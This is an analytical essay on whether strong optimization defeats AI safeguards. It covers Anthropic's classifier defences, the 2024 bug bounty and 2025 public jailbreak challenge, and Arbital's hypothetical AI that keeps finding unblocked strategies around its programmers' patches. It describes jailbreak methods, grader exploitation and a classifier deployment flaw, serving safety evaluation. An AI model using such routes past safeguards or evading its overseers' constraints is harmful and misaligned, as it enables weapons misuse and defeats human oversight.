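# The Rising Cost of Universal Jailbreaks and the Claim That Strong Optimization Defeats Safeguards

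## The claim that strong optimization defeats safeguards

Companies that run large AI models try to stop them from giving certain kinds of help, above all help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help anyway. In the first years of public chatbots, jailbreaks were easy to find, and hobbyists found them for fun. Finding them has since become much harder in a few heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), Davies compared two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the earlier one in about ten minutes and needed over seven hours for the later one, but it had still broken every model it tried.

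People worried about AI far more capable than today's have long argued that if a safeguard has any flaw, a strong enough search will find a way past it. Jailbreaks seemed to support this argument when they took little effort to find, but it is less clear what they show now that they take more.

### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and classifiers

A jailbreak does not change the model. The attacker sends input through the same channel as any other customer, and can succeed because a model trained to refuse a question may still be able to answer it. Some successful attacks produce more useful answers than others. Vague information that anyone could find in an encyclopedia is of little use to someone building a weapon, so testers often compare the answer with that of a version of the model without safeguards. Attacking a system this way with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses, is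 called red-teaming. All of this applies to models that stay on a company's own servers. Davies points out that an attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can remove the safeguards directly.

A universal jailbreak can be reused across many questions, while many other jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's classifier safeguards, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed harmful information. Anyone who has one can, in effect, use the model without its safeguards. Two well-known examples are "Do Anything Now" and "God-Mode". Each test of a safeguard uses its own thresholds for how many queries make a vast majority and how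 much detail is enough.

Universality matters because making a weapon takes many steps, and these safeguards chiefly aim to stop non-experts, who need guidance at most of them. Sharma and colleagues reason that a model gives such a person significant help only if its answers are reliable, cover nearly every step and are specific enough to act on. Reliability matters because a novice cannot tell a correct procedure from a wrong one. If a jailbreak works on each request independently with a 50% chance, it will work on all ten steps of a ten-step project about once in a thousand attempts. A real attacker could try other jailbreaks on the steps that failed, but each would take time, and the attacker would still be unable to check the results.

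The older defence is refusal training, which works on the model itself. Usually, human raters score the model's answers and the developer trains the model on those scores. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, calls this adversarial training imperfect because attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models. It also reports developers' own figures for prompt injection, a related attack that uses specially designed inputs to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time.

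A classifier safeguard blocks harmful exchanges using either a separate model or a small predictor that reads the guarded model's internal activity. In Anthropic's first design, one classifier reads what the user sends, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trains both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution" of written rules about allowed and forbidden content, so it can quickly produce new training data when it adds rules. An attacker has to get a useful answer from the guarded model and get the whole exchange past the classifiers. Bengio and colleagues call the general strategy defence-in-depth and compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but a threat gets through only where the holes line up.

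Designers can't make any of these layers as strict as they might like. A classifier that blocked every mention of chemistry would be very hard to beat, but it would make the product unusable. Sharma and colleagues therefore require a low rate of false refusals (harmless requests that the safeguard blocks) and low running costs. Their sample rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The classifier has to draw a line between the two in ordinary language, and an attacker can look for places where it drew the line badly.

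### The optimization claim

In this argument, optimization means searching through many options for one that scores well on a goal. It is stronger when the searcher tries more options or learns more from each try. For example, a teenager who rewords a request until a chatbot complies is optimizing weakly compared with a program that rewords it all night and adjusts after every refusal.

The main source for the claim is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Coral, a computer security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is harder to write than software that merely works. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If a googol of them (10^100) make the program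 misbehave, only one input in 10^2,300 is bad. A computer receiving a billion random inputs per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the system may find one. When Amber attributes the difficulty to facing a clever enemy, Coral says she is almost right, but that the "optimization" part matters more than the "adversary" part. Coral argues that any process that selects strongly for some outcome will push a system into states its designer never imagined, whether or not anyone wishes the designer harm. This extends the argument from hackers to AI systems pursuing their own goals.

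Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) puts the same thought into elementary statistics. Draw one number from a standard bell curve and the chance that it exceeds 4 is tiny. Garrabrant gives about 0.006% (the one-sided figure is nearer 0.003%, which changes nothing). Draw a million numbers, keep the largest, and it will almost certainly exceed 4. In general, if each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

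$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and a searcher needs $1/p$ tries on average, about 30,000 in the bell-curve case. The prompt-injection figure can go through the same formula: success half the time in ten tries is what a chance of roughly 7% per try would produce. A defender who makes $p$ a hundred times smaller makes random search a hundred times dearer, and that may stop a person at a keyboard without troubling a searcher who can afford a billion tries. Competent attackers also do better than the formula, because they do not guess at random. A refusal tells them something about where to look next.

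The third source explains why patching flaws one by one may not help. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a website about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalize every drug on the prohibited list. It then starts to research a new drug that isn't on the list. They forbid it to administer any psychoactive drug by force, so it considers building an external machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. After each patch the AI behaves well until its next gain in ability opens up options that the patch does not cover. *Nearest unblocked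 strategy versus learning patches* explains why these options are so close to the forbidden ones. The AI tried the forbidden behaviour because it scored highly on the AI's goal, and something very similar will probably score highly too.

Arbital attaches three conditions to this claim. The search must be able to move from a blocked option to a similar one. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant similar options, which rules out tic-tac-toe, where a programmer can check every square. And the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is a rich domain, but it fails this last condition because a chess program can recognize checkmate exactly, so it doesn't need endless patches.

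Jailbreaking seems to meet all of these conditions, though the roles are different. In Arbital's scenario, an AI searches for ways around the patches that constrain it. In a jailbreak, an outside person or program does the searching, the goal is a harmful answer, and the nearest unblocked strategy is another way of asking. The domain is human language, and nobody has an exact definition of harmful help. Training classifiers on examples may not solve this problem. According to Arbital, human-labelled examples would be unlikely to pin down every relevant dimension of a concept as complicated as "bad outcome". But that argument was about human values in general, and "detailed help with making chemical weapons" may be a much easier concept to learn.

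Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on the Arbital page. He did not expect the problem to matter much in practice, because a system that maximizes something except for a few ad hoc exclusions "looks totally doomed" and reasonable people would build something else. Yudkowsky thought the disagreement depended on whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options, and he expected that they would. Christiano's reply concerns the design of an AI's goals. It is less reassuring about jailbreaks, because the company that builds a model does not control the goals of the people who attack it.

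### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that optimization defeats safeguards may mean any of several things, and the evidence from jailbreaks bears on them differently.

The existence version of the claim is that an imperfect safeguard always leaves a way through. Taken literally, this is nearly true by definition, since an imperfect safeguard is one with a hole in it. The substantive claim is that every safeguard people actually build in a domain as rich as language is imperfect. Whether a hole exists does not depend on the attacker's strength. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral grants that if a system had no misbehaviour modes at all, it would not matter how much cleverer the enemy was. A puzzle at the start of *Optimization Amplifies* happens to illustrate the point. The number 82,000 consists entirely of 0s and 1s when written in any of the bases 2 to 5. Nobody has found a number above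 1 for which this is true in bases 2 to 6, although people have checked every candidate up to 2,000 digits. One reader objected that if no such number exists, creating a superintelligence will not change that. Even if a safeguard has a hole, a universal jailbreak may not exist, because a hole that lets one request through may not let through a whole domain of requests.

The version of the claim about effort is that a competent attacker can easily find a way through, however many defences the designer adds. Coral imagines somebody who knows no cryptography and applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, trusting that they cannot all be breakable. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gives the result to an intern, who cracks it "in an afternoon". Coral's other example is a password file whose keys a programmer has hidden in seven different places. The seventh adds little, because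 whoever has found the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly. Suppose a thief has a one-in-ten chance of opening each of seven locks. The chance of opening all seven is one in ten million if the chances are independent, but about one in a hundred if the method that opens two locks also opens the rest.

This directly challenges the Swiss cheese model, which works only to the extent that the holes in different layers are unrelated. Coral accepts that extra defences can be wise as a fallback, but she rejects relying on a series of weak ones instead of a single defence that is supposed to hold. She is also unusually willing to give a figure. She says that people without the right mindset always fail at security if the system is at all complex, and that the right mindset gives "a chance that your system takes longer than 24 hours to break." Of the three versions, hers is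 the closest to a forecast that a red team could test by timing how long a system takes to break.

The extrapolation version of the claim says that safeguards that hold against people will fail against a far stronger searcher. This was Yudkowsky's main point. In his dialogue, an AI that would hurt its makers if it became vastly more powerful counts as already trying to hurt them and failing only because it lacks the capability. The dialogue's remedy is never to run a search that does harm if it "comes up non-empty", rather than to rely on clever barriers to keep the search empty. Garrabrant gives a reason to distrust results from weak searches. If someone draws ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499, it will lie near 0 or near 1, with about equal chances. The same is true of the number furthest from 0.501. With a million numbers, however, the first rule almost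 always picks a number very close to 1, and the second a number very close to 0. An experimenter who had only ever drawn ten numbers would have had almost no sign that the difference between the rules mattered. Similarly, a safeguard could look sound in every test people can run and still fail completely under a much stronger search.

Garrabrant adds that certainty about an AI system's safety is an impossibly high standard. He asks instead for the kind of understanding engineers have of steam engines and rockets, deep enough to support confidence about untested conditions.

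### The first jailbreaks as confirmation

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained to refuse requests for illegal or dangerous help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022) records that users broke through the safeguards almost immediately and had several working methods by the end of the day. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, concluded that this whole type of approach is futile, because people will find a way to use any capability a system has. Yudkowsky, much as Coral might have, wrote that OpenAI probably thought it was trying hard but had nobody on its team as creative at breaking things as the combined internet, so its safeguards failed within a day of something smarter looking at the model.

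Some disputed this at the time, replying that OpenAI's staff very likely knew that users could get such answers and released the model regardless. If so, the speed of the break is better evidence of how much effort the company had spent on defence than of what defence can achieve. Davies also recalls a rival forecast from when he entered the field, when people thought models might become smart enough to recognise what an attacker was doing and refuse. The early jailbreaks could therefore help distinguish between the two forecasts, and through 2023 and 2024 new models kept falling to attacks that took little effort.

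In contrast to earlier results, red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the first test of Constitutional Classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. To count as universal in that test, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Anyone who counted the early jailbreaks as evidence that strong optimization defeats safeguards must also count failures to jailbreak a model as evidence against that claim. An outcome supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the opposite outcome is then evidence against the claim. That opposite outcome may even be the stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first-day jailbreak of ChatGPT was 95% likely if the claim was true and 60% likely if it was false. The jailbreak then favours the claim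 by a factor of about 1.6, while a first day without one would have favoured its denial by a factor of 8.

But the rule strictly applies only to two outcomes of the same test, and attacking a chatbot with refusal training in 2022 is a different test from attacking a classifier-guarded system two years later. The three versions of the claim also imply different forecasts. So if easy jailbreaks counted as evidence for the claim that strong optimization defeats safeguards, do hard ones count against it, and against which version?

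## The invited bug bounty of 2024 and the first classifier system

The safeguard that survived those 3,000 hours was a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be usable as a product. How strongly its survival counts as evidence depends on how it worked, how hard people tried to break it, and what success required.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts from the constitution, which lists restricted and permitted subjects. In the chemical weapons version, which Sharma and colleagues print in full, the permitted list includes the chemistry of cooking and cosmetics. It also includes counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals, because the classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content and should let other subjects pass, even harmful ones. Training on examples from the permitted list made the classifiers over 40% more robust to jailbreaks,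 probably because Anthropic decides how readily a classifier blocks by checking how often it wrongly blocks harmless text. A classifier that often blocks harmless chemistry has to be set to block less readily, which lets more jailbreaks through.

Anthropic uses an unguarded model to turn the rules into examples. The model writes questions on every subject in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. In a step called augmentation, software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. The changes preserve the meaning, so each example keeps its "harmful" or "harmless" label, and the classifier has to learn to judge by meaning rather than wording. Arbital argued that an attacker who finds one request blocked will move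 to a similar one, and augmentation is an attempt to block those similar requests in advance.

For the prototype, Anthropic also had a model write new attacks, and added the ones that worked to the training data. At first, many of these attacks drew answers that had little to do with the forbidden question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Anthropic then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what an unguarded model would have written, and balanced them with harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, these attacks and questions made up less than 2% of the training examples. Contractors also supplied ordinary harmless text.

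Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier is a language model. Its prompt template combines everything the user has sent with a question about whether it is harmful, and the next word it generates is its verdict. Anthropic also trained it to catch attempts to get around the output classifier. The output classifier has a harder task because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so it updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word). If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user keeps the text that has already appeared, so the classifier has to recognize a harmful answer early.

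The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, reflects this. Take an answer with tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

Here $p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate, based on only the first $T'$ tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the answer is harmful, the penalty is about 0.1 for an estimate of 90% and about 2.3 for an estimate of 10%. The sum adds up this penalty over every token. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting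 the next token. It limits overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The label describes the whole answer even when the classifier has seen only three words of it. Many harmful and harmless answers open with the same three words, and in those cases the classifier does best by estimating how often that opening leads to a harmful answer. The estimate should rise or fall as the answer goes on.

The system can't restart an answer once it has stopped it, so the highest score so far determines whether the answer is stopped. Sharma and colleagues found that training on this running maximum worked better than training on each token's own score, but it could make training unstable because the classifier learned only from the highest-scoring token. They began with the separate scores and moved gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

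The designers still have to choose the thresholds. For the prototype, Anthropic put robustness first, and the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude.ai, its chatbot.

### The bounty and its grading

Anthropic announced the bounty on 8 August 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The company offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. Participation was by invitation through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal programme for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

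Eight hundred people applied for the bug bounty. Anthropic used one of its models to grade the applications for effort, ethics and skill, and invited 405 people, including professors, hobbyists and full-time bounty hunters. It counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's developer interfaces, and Anthropic told them how the defences were arranged.

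Participants did not record their hours, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs. They divided the logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person sent at least one query, and chose the block length that made the totals best match what 69 participants had reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "3,000 hours" in headlines reflects the low end of that range, but people may overstate their hours in surveys, which would make the whole estimate too high. The mean estimate works out to about 26 hours for each of the 183 participants.

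Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To grade the results, Anthropic collected five answers to each question from an unguarded model, had a language model list the key points in each, and merged the lists into one rubric of the points that recurred. Another language model then counted how many of those points a participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average score.

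A pass therefore required only about a third of the merged rubric, because unguarded answers typically covered about two-thirds of it and a participant needed half their average score. On a twelve-point rubric, the average unguarded answer would score eight, and a participant would need four.

Participants filed 113 reports, and Anthropic excluded 28 that were invalid, off topic or replaced by a later version. None of the remaining 85 answered all ten questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. Even when they combined each participant's reports, the best participant reached six. Payments rose with the number of questions answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in all, or about $20 per estimated hour of work.

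Participants in the bounty found many jailbreaks but no universal ones, a result that depends on where Anthropic set the threshold for "universal". Nine reports answered at least seven of the ten questions at half detail. If seven had counted as "the vast majority", the phrase in Sharma and colleagues' definition, participants would have found about one universal jailbreak every 520 hours. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with more than 30 reports passing the easiest and only four passing the hardest, so a different set of ten could have moved the result in either direction.

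Anthropic reasonably replies that the pass mark was generous. Its staff read the high-scoring reports and found that many answers had earned rubric points for related technical material that lacked the dangerous details and would not have helped anyone carry out the task. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest component, which here appeared to be the grading and not the classifiers.

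This is a small example of what the optimization claim predicts. Anthropic tied the bounty to a score, 183 people looked for ways to raise it, and they found a flaw in the scoring before they found a fatal one in the classifiers. Some of the 4,720 hours therefore went into beating the rubric. Participants earned the money once their answers had half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to seek more.

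On the other hand, participants got feedback from a grader, which a novice trying to build a weapon would not have. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try again.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment mistake by Anthropic that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. They left it out of the results because the classifier had worked, which is reasonable for judging how good the classifiers are. But the optimization claim is about whether a search finds any way past the safeguard, including through a flaw in how the classifier was deployed. On that reading, the bounty found one universal jailbreak in the system as Anthropic ran it.

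### What zero successes can show

A run of failures puts a limit on how easy success can have been. Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $r$ per hour of work. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is then

$$e^{-rT}.$$

The 95% upper limit on the success rate $r$ is the rate at which the chance of finding none is 5%, which happens when $rT$ is about 3. With $T=4{,}720$, the limit is about one success per 1,575 hours. It would be about one per 1,080 hours if the true number of hours was at the bottom of Sharma and colleagues' interval, and about one per 2,480 hours if it was at the top. If the deployment mistake counts as a success, the limit for $T=4{,}720$ is about one per 995 hours.

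These figures are lower limits on the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The data would fit a true figure of 2,000 hours or 2 million, and would also fit if no universal jailbreak existed. The bounty therefore cannot test the existence version of the optimization claim, which is only that some way past the safeguards exists.

The bounty result does bear on the version of the claim about effort. The expert in MIRI's dialogue talked about systems that break within 24 hours. If this prototype had taken 24 hours of work to break on average, its chance of surviving 4,720 hours would have been about 1 in $10^{85}$, and it would still be negligible under any plausible error in the estimate of hours.

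The weak point of the calculation is that it assumes a constant success rate per hour, which makes 1,575 people working for an hour each as likely to succeed as one person working for 1,575 hours. In practice, attackers learn from earlier attempts. If a skilled person needs 100 hours of building on those attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a crowd averaging 26 hours each might never find one, however many people are in it. Some participants will have worked far more than 26 hours, but the limit still applies only to a pool of similar people working in the same way. It doesn't show how long a determined expert would need.

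Mrinank Sharma, who led the Anthropic team, said that no system is perfect and that the question is how much effort a jailbreak takes. "If the amount of effort is high enough, that deters a lot of people," he said, as quoted in the Communications of the ACM article *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*. Timothy Bates, a technology professor interviewed for the same article, expected criminals to break most defences relatively quickly.

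### The price of strictness

A refusal rate of 44% makes the result much less impressive. The prototype also took a lot of compute to run, because its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded.

Sharma and colleagues therefore built a successor that was practical to deploy. Its classifiers used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted subjects, more training data and more kinds of augmentation. It covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts aimed at a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86%, with refusal training alone, to 4.4%.

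Sharma and colleagues measured the 86% only on attempts that had drawn a harmful answer from an unguarded model, so it is not the success rate of a typical jailbreak. The threshold for a successful attack was about a quarter of the unguarded model's coverage, lower than in the bounty, which made the test harder for the defence. The test also included attempts built by methods that Anthropic had kept out of the training data. No single method got answers to all ten test questions.

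The researchers also checked whether the output classifier stopped answers soon enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 complete answers in a test. They then cut each answer the output classifier had caught at the point where the user would have stopped seeing it, and had a language model judge the remaining fragment. The fragment was already harmful in only 117 cases, about 1% of attempts.

This system increased refusals and compute use much less than the prototype had. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

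The refusals were unevenly distributed, however. In conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. On a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues measured a false refusal rate of 26%, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. The classifier evidently did not distinguish well between advanced chemistry and dangerous chemistry. Larger classifiers were more robust, and they generally made fewer false refusals at the same level of robustness. More training data also improved robustness. A defender with more computing power can therefore make some improvement in both robustness and false refusals.

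This test ran a fixed collection of attacks against the successor, and nobody looked at which ones failed and adjusted them. Such a test estimates what share of a given set of attacks gets through. The optimization claim is about what happens when somebody builds on the 4.4% that got through. People in the bounty did build on their successful attacks, but against a system that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so neither test put a usable system up against attackers who could adapt.

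Later tests went less well for the defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on newer designs, reports on a version that still had separate input and output classifiers but refused only about 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chats. Red teamers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight target questions with half the detail of the unguarded model. They reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one. The public challenge of February 2025 also ended with a universal jailbreak.

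The 27-hour and 1,575-hour figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that the strict thresholds made the system about sixty times harder to break. The first is how long the successful attackers took, excluding the time of everyone who failed. The second is the total time of all participants divided by an upper limit on the number of successes. The guarded model, the classifiers and the questions had also changed. Still, attackers found four universal jailbreaks in the later test and none in 2024, so the prototype's tendency to refuse probably contributed to the 2024 result.

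How much is unclear, because some evidence suggests that much of the 44% was unnecessary. Anthropic used the improved methods to retrain classifiers for the prototype's original subjects, then replayed prompts from the bounty against them. These classifiers let fewer attacks through than the prototype had and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the participants had written those prompts against the old classifiers, and might have written different ones against the new classifiers.

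### What each classifier added

Sharma and colleagues used a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty's many real attempts to measure what each layer of the defence contributed. They ran the same prompts against the model with different safeguards switched on, and counted an attempt as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Safeguards in place | Share of prompts that succeeded |
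|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The top row shows that the model with no safeguards gave a passing answer to only one prompt in six, although such a model should answer nearly everything. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. The altered questions often no longer asked for what was on the rubric, so even a model with no safeguards would not have supplied it. This is an important part of how such a safeguard works, because the attacker has to find a request that the classifiers accept and that still produces the forbidden answer, and changes that help with one can hurt the other.

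The table shows that refusal training removed about an eighth of the successes. The input classifier then cut the rate by a factor of seven, and the output classifier cut what remained by a factor of four, for a combined 28-fold reduction compared with refusal training alone.

The sample doesn't show that refusal training does almost nothing, because all of these prompts came from people who were attacking the full system and knew that the model would refuse a blunt request. They had no reason to send prompts that refusal training would have caught. The same problem affects the other rows. An attacker who faced only the input classifier would have written different prompts, and might have done much better than 2%. The table shows how much each layer contributed to stopping one set of attacks. It doesn't show whether the effort needed to beat several layers is the product of the efforts needed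 to beat each one.

### From single answers to a whole project

In the previous section's ten-step example, a jailbreak either works or fails at each step. Sharma and colleagues offer a slightly more detailed model.

They imagine a project with $N$ steps, all of which must succeed. At each step, a non-expert has a 95% chance of success with a fully detailed answer, 50% with an answer that has half the detail, and 5% otherwise. They base the attacker on the bounty's best participant, who got full detail on six questions out of ten. They therefore assume that at every step the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a half-detailed one.

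The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The chance of finishing the project is higher, because half-detailed answers sometimes suffice. Each step succeeds with a chance of

$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.5=0.77,$$

and ten steps with a chance of $0.77^{10}$, or about 7.3%. With an unguarded model it would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. So for a ten-step project the safeguard reduces the chance of success by a factor of about eight.

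The reduction grows quickly with the number of steps in the project. For fifty steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, based on random draws from the model, while multiplying the stated probabilities gives about 36,000-fold. They call the model illustrative, and its assumptions err in both directions. It overstates a typical attacker's success because it uses the best of more than a hundred participants, and generous grading inflated that participant's results. But it also leaves out second attempts, when a real person could notice a bad answer and ask again.

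The model's result depends most on the assumption that the quality of the answer at each step is independent of the others, so getting past the safeguard on step three doesn't make step four any easier. That may be roughly right for an attacker who has to find a new trick for each question. It is wrong for a universal jailbreak, because by definition whatever worked on step three also works on step four.

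Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of holding a jailbreak that gives full detail on everything, and otherwise gets half detail on everything. The odds for any single step stay the same, but the chance of ten detailed answers rises from 0.6% to 60%, and the chance of finishing the ten-step project rises from 7.3% to about 36%. For fifty steps, the chance of finishing is nearly 5%, compared with about 1 in 500,000 if the steps are independent. The model's large reductions depend on the attacker having to get lucky separately at each step, which is unnecessary once they have a universal jailbreak.

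This is why the bounty's requirement to get answers to all ten questions was more informative than an average success rate across questions. A safeguard that blocks 99.5% of prompts could still be nearly worthless if one of the prompts it missed used a method that worked on everything.

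## The public challenges of 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online, protected by classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, and invited anyone to try to break it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, arranged as levels. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all eight questions.

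### Who took part, and on what terms

Anthropic reports that 13,960 people tried the challenge, spending an estimated 10,000 hours or more on over 800,000 chats. Only 339 of them passed at least one level. The headline figures of over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours describe this group, which averaged roughly 900 chats and 11 hours per person. Everyone else averaged about half an hour. Six people seem to have passed the seventh level and four the eighth.

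Two of the conditions made the attackers' work easier than it would be in real life. Attackers learned right away from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. The grader used a Claude model to compare the answer with one from an unguarded model. A real attacker could check an answer only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so a trick that worked once kept working. In ordinary service, the company could look for users who keep triggering the classifiers, investigate them, and retrain the classifiers on the tricks those users had found.

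Other conditions also made the challenge harder. Participants had a week, compared with two months in the 2024 bounty, and a real attacker might take longer still. Anthropic announced no prizes until 5 February, the third day, which left five days for anyone who would only work for money. It offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

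The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again, and most users who met a refusal resubmitted. The company also regraded submissions from the two people who had stopped at the last level. These errors probably didn't hinder attackers much. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the grader passed answers that lacked the dangerous details, which was the main weakness of the grading in the bounty.

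### One universal jailbreak, or as many as four

All four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions, so the number of universal jailbreaks depends on what else the definition requires. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who competed as a team, to be universal. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline because he had to change it considerably for some questions and supply parts of the answer himself to pass the last one. Valen Tagliabue, the first to clear all the levels, and Andres Aldana used jailbreaks that did not meet the contest's criteria. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two who had won neither of the original prizes.

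The distinction is reasonable because an attacker who has to supply part of an answer already knows something a novice would not. Similarly, someone who clears eight levels with several jailbreaks may have to search for another one to get a ninth answer. Still, a defender would be unwise to ignore the other three. They show that persistent people could get every answer on the list, and a borderline jailbreak might need only a little more work to become universal.

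The choice of definition also changes the estimated cost. The calculation for the bounty assumed a constant rate of $r$ successes per hour. On the same assumption, the chance of exactly $k$ successes in $T$ hours is

$$\frac{e^{-rT}(rT)^k}{k!}.$$

For one success, the 95% range for $rT$ is about 0.025 to 5.57. At the lower end, the chance of one or more successes would be only 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of one or none would be only 2.5%. Dividing 3,700 hours by these values gives about 660 to 146,000 hours per success.

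That range easily includes values that fit the bounty, where nobody succeeded in an estimated 4,720 hours. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, a single success somewhere in the combined 8,420 hours would have had a 44% chance of falling in the challenge. One success there and none in the bounty is therefore an unremarkable split. The looser definitions give different results:

| What counts as a success | Successes | Hours per success | 95% range in hours | Chance that all would fall in the challenge if both systems were equally hard |
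|---|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | 660 to 146,000 | 44% |
| A universal or borderline jailbreak | 2 | 1,850 | 510 to 15,300 | 19% |
| Clearing all eight levels by any means | 4 | 925 | 360 to 3,400 | 4% |

On the loosest definition, the challenge looks easier than the bounty, but the last row measures success differently for each. No single report in the bounty answered all ten questions, whereas a participant in the challenge could use a different jailbreak for each level. An easier challenge would still be unsurprising, since the bounty's prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic and its questions covered four kinds of weapon instead of one.

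Another problem with the 3,700-hour total is that it covers only the 339 people who had passed at least one level. Anthropic chose them to see how the system performed against people with some jailbreaking experience, whereas in the bounty it had selected people by how active they were, regardless of success. Selecting by success leaves out hours that produced nothing and makes the safeguard look weaker. With all 10,000 hours included, the range for one success becomes about 1,800 to 395,000 hours. The better total depends on the type of attacker, and someone seriously planning an attack probably resembles the 339 more than the thousands who left after half an hour.

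### Signs that the attackers were learning

All of these ranges assume that an hour on the first day is as likely to bring success as an hour on the last. The timing of the four wins suggests otherwise. If each win was equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance that all four would fall on the last two is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^4\approx 0.7\%.$$

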